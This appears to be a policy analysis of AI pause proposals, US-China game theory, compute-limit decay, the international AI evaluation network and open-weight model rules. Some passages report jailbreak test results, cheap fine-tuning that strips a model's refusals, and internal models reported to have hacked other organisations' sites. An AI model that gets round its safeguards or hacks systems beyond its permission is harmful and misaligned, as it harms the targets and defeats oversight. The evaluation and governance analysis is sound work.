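MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without binding anyone else, the draft estimates that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps two years. A purely bilateral deal would therefore provide about four times as much time as an American pause, but far less than decades.

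Two rivals acting together would also control the supply of AI chips more tightly than the American alliance does now. A company that loses access to Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei, but if Beijing joined the embargo, the company would have no other large supplier. Coe and Vaynman describe much the same cooperation behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fragmentation into two blocs would therefore not rule out a pause. A third bloc with its own chip industry would be a much greater obstacle, because it could supply every state that refused to pause.

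Neither the United States nor China could force the other to comply with a pause. Sanctions would be costly to both. A council with two members cannot outvote either of them, so the dispute over the veto in the Baruch Plan would never arise. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed development. Whether that is enough to deter cheating depends on what each side expects to gain.

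### When pausing is worth the risk

The choice can be set out as a game between two states, each of which either pauses or races. Suppose that each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Let *p* be the chance that the other state pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

A state should pause if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, but with less to gain from a joint pause.

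If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing for any probability *p* that the other state pauses. Even a state that was certain the other would pause would race, because it would rather win than share a pause. If racing alone is worth R, a state must be at least 2/(6 − R) confident that the other will pause before it is willing to pause itself, and this threshold reaches 100% when R is 4.

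A government's view of the danger can move it from one situation to the other. Suppose the values of 5, 2 and 0 hold only if AI stays under control, and if either state races, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves both at −20. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 25*d*, both racing is worth 2 − 22*d*, and pausing while the other races is worth −20*d*, because a disaster would also harm the state that paused. A joint pause is still worth 4.

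| Chance of disaster | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the other side needed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | No confidence is enough |
| 5% | 3.75 | 88% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 55% |
| 20% | 0 | 29% |

At 8%, racing alone is worth 3, as in the original game, and the confidence required is 65%. According to MIRI's draft, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. The −20 is invented, and a government that thought extinction infinitely bad would need almost no confidence. But the pattern does not depend on the exact number. Fear of disaster makes a joint pause more attractive, but a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because pausing alone would not remove the danger. That would change only if two racers were considerably more dangerous than one.

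Both governments also have to think the risk is high enough to justify a pause. If Washington put the risk at 10% and Beijing put it at 2%, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. An accident that frightens both governments therefore does more to bring about a pause than a private warning from American scientists. A government would also have to see a greater risk before it agreed to pause if it expected the winner of the race to rule the world than if it expected several countries to end up with similar systems.

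Inspections can change the incentives even if nobody's view of the danger changes. In the earlier case, racing alone is worth 5 and there is no risk of disaster. If the paused side has a 50% chance of noticing early and rejoining the race, which leaves both sides at 2, the value of cheating falls to 3.5 and the value of being cheated rises to 1. Each side again needs to be 2/3 confident that the other will pause. With a 90% chance of early detection, the confidence needed is only about 11%. Early detection therefore helps sustain a pause more than force does, at least between the two main rivals. But it works only if the cheated side can catch up, which would be easier for the United States than for China because the United States has a much larger stock of chips.

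### Why a fixed compute limit decays

Suppose the two powers agreed on a limit and both kept to it. Their researchers could still find ways to get more out of each calculation. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run achieves what once took *g*ᵗ times as much computing. Setting this equal to 10 gives

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

MIRI's draft uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that *g* is about 3, meaning that efficiency triples each year, and Parshall's 2026 estimate is the same. At that rate, developers under a fixed compute limit could do after about 2.1 years what once took ten times the compute. This would take 3.3 years if efficiency doubled each year and 1.4 years if it improved fivefold. After ten years at the threefold rate, a model within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that would take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, roughly 3,000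 times what GPT-4 used.

DeepSeek-R1, for example, came out less than two years after GPT-4 and was clearly better at mathematics and programming, although it took only about a fifth as much computing to train.

If the council kept lowering the limit, it would have to shrink the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. It would soon have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers both wrong and impractical. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that makes training more efficient. If the ban cut annual efficiency gains from threefold to 1.2-fold, they would take more than 12 years to loosen the limit tenfold.

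A low limit also leaves a margin of safety. If a model trained with today's methods becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁶ would work for about two years before efficiency gains made models trained within it dangerous, while MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would work for a little over six. Under the lower limit, inspectors could also miss a small violation without missing a dangerous one.

Averages may be misleading here because some advances come all at once. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. An invention like that would use up nearly two years of the margin without warning. A limit on training also does not stop developers from improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it.

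### The cryptography pause of late 2026

American companies recently paused one line of AI research at their government's request, without a matching pause abroad. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

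All three companies agreed, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had held back since October, and Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose an immediate, widespread threat.

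Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement that did not mention a pause. According to the version on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks. They promised to move their systems to newer encryption, which does not have these weaknesses, by the middle of 2027. But they said that other countries have laboratories too, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

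They took that argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond, but objects to slowing the research itself. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many independent cryptographers would say the same. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) calls the pause unwise and expects it to fail. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

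The dates partly support this objection. If the American discoveries date from September, for instance, and Chinese models are four to nine months behind, a Chinese company could repeat them between January and June 2027, about when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own encryption. Most other organisations will take longer. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The pause has given foreign cryptographers time to catch up on this subject, but it has not used up two-thirds of the companies' general lead, because they have continued to improve their models in other ways.

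The NSA is considering stricter rules. Geo News reports that they might require researchers to have security clearances and let the agency see important findings first. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the US government will classify their work and forbid them to read it. In the 1990s, the United States tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

The episode is better evidence about what governments can do at home than about an international pause. An American agency persuaded the three leading companies to stop valuable research within months, apparently without a new law, and kept the halt secret for much of that time. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or held back several unreleased models. A pause that covers the leading American companies is evidently much easier to get than the failure of the 2023 letter suggested.

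Between states, though, cryptography is close to the worst case for a pause. A government that alone can read its rivals' messages gains a great deal and does not risk losing control of the mathematics. In the game's terms, racing alone is worth 5 and *d* is near zero. Superintelligence might be different, because the state that built it could be its first victim. Goldwasser's objection still applies to the part of a pause that bans research, since a new training method is also mathematics that someone else can discover.

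### How strong the case for a pause is

A coordinated pause suits a divided world better than a strategy of staying ahead does. A lead of only a few months leaves little time for safety work, whereas both sides can pause for as long as they agree to. The Cold War record also suggests that agreements work better between near-equals. The two leading AI powers together control nearly all the supply of AI chips, and either can leave the agreement if it catches the other cheating. Even a pause that collapsed after a year would give safety researchers an extra year to work.

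The leading companies are also more open to a pause than they were in 2023. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, and largely restarted once they strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic then said the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordinating to slow AI's self-improvement. Companies say this partly because each wants its competitors to stop too, and a joint pause is meant to solve that problem.

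The strongest evidence against a pause is the difficulty of verifying it. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in China, inspectors would have to account for all but about 40 of its 1.12 million chips. MIRI can answer that small violations would not matter while the margin lasted, but the margin depends on the research ban. A government could cheat by having a few dozen trusted researchers work secretly on better training methods. They would need little equipment, and AI could do a growing share of the work. A limit on large training runs for two or three years is much easier to defend than a halt for decades, because it would end before secret gains in efficiency had added up.

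Both sides lack the political will for a pause. MIRI lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of its plan, and President Trump opposes even a slowdown. China would have to accept a freeze while the United States had several times as much computing power and could resume faster. Amodei thinks China is very unlikely to join. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also expressed doubt in September, though its full headline included advice not to count the two presidents out.

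MIRI's researchers proposed a staged version of their plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building, which would give each government some evidence about whether it could trust the other before either gave anything up. But delay makes the later stages harder, because MIRI's draft assumes that states will stop before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of the work of developing better AI. Once such a model exists, limiting training is not enough, and inspectors would also have to control what people use existing models for. In late 2026 the leading companies' models already help to build their successors, so an agreement signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

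## The international network of AI evaluation institutes

Governments that would not agree to a pause may still agree on how to measure what AI models can do. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on this since November 2024 through a network of public institutes, which compare test methods and run some tests together. The network doesn't need a chokepoint or a lead over China, but it does need access to models, and American companies own the most capable ones.

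### Ten members and no legal powers

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the American member. The network cannot order a company to submit a model for testing, and its members are free to ignore its guidance.

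The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains. Two leading members had already dropped the word earlier in 2025, when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a presidential order of 29 September 2026 on federal agencies' vocabulary, which The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) describes. The network's new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member.

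The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document advises outside testers on automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It recommends, for example, that testers grade every model by the same criteria, but it lets them prompt each one differently to find out the most it can do. A shared prompt that suits American models might make a Chinese model look weaker than it is.

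The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things they could not do alone, or how to interpret results. Those subjects matter most for catastrophic misuse, so the members have started with the easier part. UK AISI promises further guidance, with particular attention to agents, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

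### How a joint test works

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial test of one model before the founding meeting, according to *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024). A larger exercise then tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore led the work, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) also names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders.

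The institutes started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, either themselves or by correcting machine translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

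Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, on the prompts. A third model assessed whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and would not help someone planning harm. People fluent in each language also assessed the answers, and their judgment was final when it differed from the model's.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which was which. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, and all came within roughly 10 to 15% of it. Both models' weakest area overall was jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

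The judge model disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt, for instance, asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test required and recommended seeing a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

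A judge that makes so many mistakes cannot reliably measure a gap of 10 to 15 points between languages. Testers therefore still need fluent speakers who know local law, and a network can find them more easily than one institute can. Canada's graders noticed, for example, that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work in Canada, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

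The results are only indicative, because the institutes ran most tests once, with few graders. The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand with over 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

In July 2025 the network published its third joint test, which covered agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's part in the test's cybersecurity strand. Agents did worse than chatbots had in the earlier exercise. Even in the best combinations of model and type of risk, they passed 60 to 70% of the safety tests, compared with about 99% for the chatbots. UK AISI warns that the two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is better evidence that agents did worse than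 of how much worse they did.

### Testing American models by permission

The multilingual exercise used open-weight models, but the strongest American models are closed, so an institute needs the developer's consent to test one before release. UK AISI has been better than most at getting that consent. Leading companies have voluntarily let it test models early, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

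In September 2026 this arrangement broke down for a few weeks. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that by 25 September this had happened twice within a month.

Politico had reported the reason the day before. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to some American organisations, and said it was working with the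 government to extend access to foreign partners. Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models. This reason is plausible, because a model that is good at finding security flaws will find them in American systems too, and a foreign institute with early access could learn of them before anyone had fixed them. But the same reasoning would apply to every future model that is good at hacking, and Britain most needs to test those models.

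In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Neither the White House nor the companies had commented.

American dominance therefore both helps the network and makes it vulnerable. Because a few American companies make nearly all frontier models, an institute can cover most of the frontier with a handful of voluntary agreements. But the US government can also end that access by asking those companies to withdraw it, without passing a new law. Britain coordinates the network and is among the closest allies of the United States, yet it had no way to insist on access. An institute in a country with its own frontier developers could at least offer access to their models in return.

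### China's own safety body

China does not belong to the network. Its nearest equivalent to a member institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The association is a coalition of existing organisations and has no single government testing agency at its centre. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

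One purpose of the association was to represent Chinese AI safety work abroad, while its members continued to do the research. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so Chinese and Western evaluators already look for some of the same dangers. But a foreign institute that wanted to share a confidential finding would have to choose which member to tell, without knowing which state agencies would also see the finding.

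### How the United States tests Chinese models

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American evaluators can test them without asking permission. CAISI's first major evaluation of this kind appeared in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* ranked DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and listed censorship among the risks to users. That November, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged Moonshot AI's model to be China's most capable so far, though behind the leading American models.

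The clearest account of the method is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then combined the scores from many benchmarks using a technique that examiners developed to compare students who sit different questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

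1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by roughly ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

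By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with American models that were two months old. The results depended heavily on which tests each side chose.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
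| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model was at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the three public tests, but more than 30 points behind on the two with hidden questions. A model that saw public questions in training would show this pattern. A weaker model would too, because the public tests have become too easy to separate strong models. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since the model was also 39 points behind on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from an existing platform's challenges.

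A Chinese developer could reasonably object that nobody outside the US government can check PortBench, which CAISI designed and keeps private. CAISI is also an interested party. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. A technical objection is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which describes neither skill when a model is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking.

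CAISI has good answers to the charge of bias. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it publishes findings that favour Chinese companies. For example, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaking and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is also close to Epoch AI's independent average of seven months. The estimate is probably about right, but Chinese officials have little reason to accept it from CAISI.

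The British and American institutes tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, together that month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never wrote an attack that took full control, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

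Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so it shows that the model can complete the attack but gives little indication of how often it would. The simulated network also had no defenders. The tests showed more clearly that the model's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting the attacks.

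### Whether "AI safety" means the same thing everywhere

Even if two blocs trusted each other's testers, they might not want to test for the same things. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the United States, the European Union and China mean different things by "AI safety". In their view, the EU regulates AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They conclude that technical adjustments cannot align the three approaches.

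Their evidence is a count of which words appear near each other in official documents from 2023 to 2025, such as the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They slide a window of 15 words or fixed phrases along each text and compare how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

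Here *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU documents, with a score of 0.52, and "robustness" in the American ones, with 0.38. In the Chinese documents it was *wending*, "stability", with 0.24.

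The European result is solid, because "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows, but the American one is very weak. The window moves one word at a time, so a word that occurs once falls in 15 windows. In Guo and Zhang's tables, the count is exactly 15 for both "robustness" and "reliability", the next word on the list. The claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property therefore rests largely on one appearance of each word. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the corpus partly describes a policy that no longer exists.

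The Chinese result has a different problem. *Anquan* means both safety and security, and a calculation from the published scores puts it in more than a third of all the Chinese windows. Nearly every other term in the list almost always appears near it. "Stability" shares 128 of its 135 windows with *anquan*, while "rights and interests" shares all 75. "Stability" ranks first partly because it occurs more often. The results for the two languages also can't be compared directly, because the English texts have separate words for safety and security.

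Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do, but their general point has some support beyond the word counts. CAISI treats censorship in DeepSeek's models as a defect, whereas Chinese rules require developers to keep politically forbidden content out of their models' answers, so no common pass mark could satisfy both governments. But whether a model can break into a simulated network does not depend on how safety is defined, so testers in Beijing and London who ran the same 32-step attack would get comparable results.

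### What can cross between blocs

Test methods pass between blocs most easily because the institutes publish them. CAISI tested DeepSeek's model with Inspect, a free toolkit from UK AISI. Singapore has released its own toolkit, Moonshot (unrelated to the company), and the prompts from the multilingual exercise. A Chinese laboratory can download all of these without joining the network. Agreement on how to report results could spread the same way. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles such as stating a test's purpose, giving the uncertainty in the results and describing the method fully enough for others to repeat it.

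Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and on ways to defeat safeguards. Two blocs could still compare scores on these subjects if each wrote its own test questions following a shared design, though neither could be sure that the other's questions were as hard.

Each bloc can also test the other's open-weight models, but the results tend to come late. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The British and American assessment appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The institutes could warn defenders in that time, but they had no power to delay the release. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone who runs it on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

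A common format for reporting incidents would need even less trust. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and NIST has published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. If Chinese developers recorded the same details, such as what the model did and which safeguard failed, each side could learn from whatever the other chose to publish, though the format would not make either disclose embarrassing incidents. FIRST's severity scale for software flaws is similarly useful to non-members.

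Unreleased models and classified tests will almost certainly stay inside a bloc, and often inside one country. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence and intelligence agencies on the rest. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the network's ten members are outside that alliance. The American government kept new models even from Britain for several weeks. It will not share them with China, so Chinese evaluators can expect to learn what an American model does no earlier than its customers do.

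## National safety rules and open-weight models from another bloc

The evaluation institutes cannot compel anyone, but California, New York, the European Union and China all have binding rules for AI developers. The American and European rules put their heaviest duties on a few large companies. That makes sense if those companies develop dangerous capabilities some time before anyone else, but it works much less well if a developer outside the rules soon publishes a comparable model that anyone can download.

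### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Either state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

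Neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The idea of a published framework came from AI companies' voluntary policies, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer complies largely by keeping the promises in its own framework, and it can promise less by revising the framework and publishing its reasons.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must test for such risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

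China regulates services more than models. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment, register with the authorities and keep forbidden political content out of the answers. The measures exempt developers that do not serve the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a company that only published models for foreigners. However, the leading Chinese developers also run services at home.

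### One model under four sets of rules

In July 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, an open-weight model. It uses 32 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total was roughly

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2's training compute is less than a third of the EU's threshold and 3% of California's. To reach California's threshold, Moonshot would have needed to train the model on about 520 trillion tokens. Newer Chinese models are larger, but if training efficiency keeps tripling annually, developers will be able to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in a little over three years using only as much compute as Kimi K2.

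Now suppose that Moonshot publishes a successor large enough to pass both thresholds, and that companies in San Francisco and Berlin download it.

| Rules | Hold over Moonshot | Hold over the company that downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Only if its revenue is above $500 million, and fines would be hard to collect | Little, unless the company does enough training of its own |
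| EU AI Act | Full duties on paper, and the Commission can demand withdrawal from the market | Strong if the company retrains the model heavily, weaker otherwise |
| China's 2023 measures | Cover the services it offers in China | None abroad |

Moonshot could try to avoid the European duties by forbidding European use in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a company in Berlin nevertheless built the model into a product for the European market, that company would take on the model developer's duties. But if the Commission ordered a withdrawal, neither it nor Moonshot could delete the copies that people already had.

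In the opposite direction, a Chinese company that offered the public a chatbot based on an American open-weight model would have to register the chatbot and make its answers comply with Chinese law, but the American developer would have no obligations to the Chinese government. Each government therefore has much more power over a local business that uses a foreign model than over the foreign developer, and almost none over a criminal in its own country who downloads the model.

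Criminals can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training of Meta's Llama 2 70B and nearly eliminated its refusals of harmful requests. The developer of a closed model can also screen requests with separate programs, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave those protections out. Open models are therefore easier to misuse, compared with closed ones, than tests of their refusals suggest, and American government testers had already found DeepSeek's model far easier to misuse than American ones.

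Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. But a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because finding security flaws takes much the same skills as programming.

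### How far Chinese models have spread

Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because one copy can serve millions of people and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

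A congressional investigation provides better evidence of how American companies use these models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee obtained documents from three companies and published their findings on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

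Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not include their use. They ran the models in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Cost is a large part of the attraction. David Edelman of MIT said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that some American companies privately admit they are uncomfortable with Chinese models but use them because they cost 5% as much as American ones.

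The two Republican chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one model but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven, though the companies' own figures are harder to dismiss on those grounds.

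An assistant for Airbnb guests poses little safety risk in itself, but a finding about Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, is more worrying. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has an interest in this comparison, but NIST also called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a few thousand dollars of computing would be enough to remove its safeguards.

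Attackers are already using cheaper models. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, so the warning does not show how much of the rise came from open models, let alone Chinese ones.

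### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

The American companies that SB 53 covers have also planned for competitors that take fewer precautions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more restrictive than the announcement's opening sentence. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released such a system. It then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" for that capability, but only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's and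 provide evidence that they are.

Under another passage, which gets less attention, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the existing risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a competitor's carelessness could influence a release without any public announcement.

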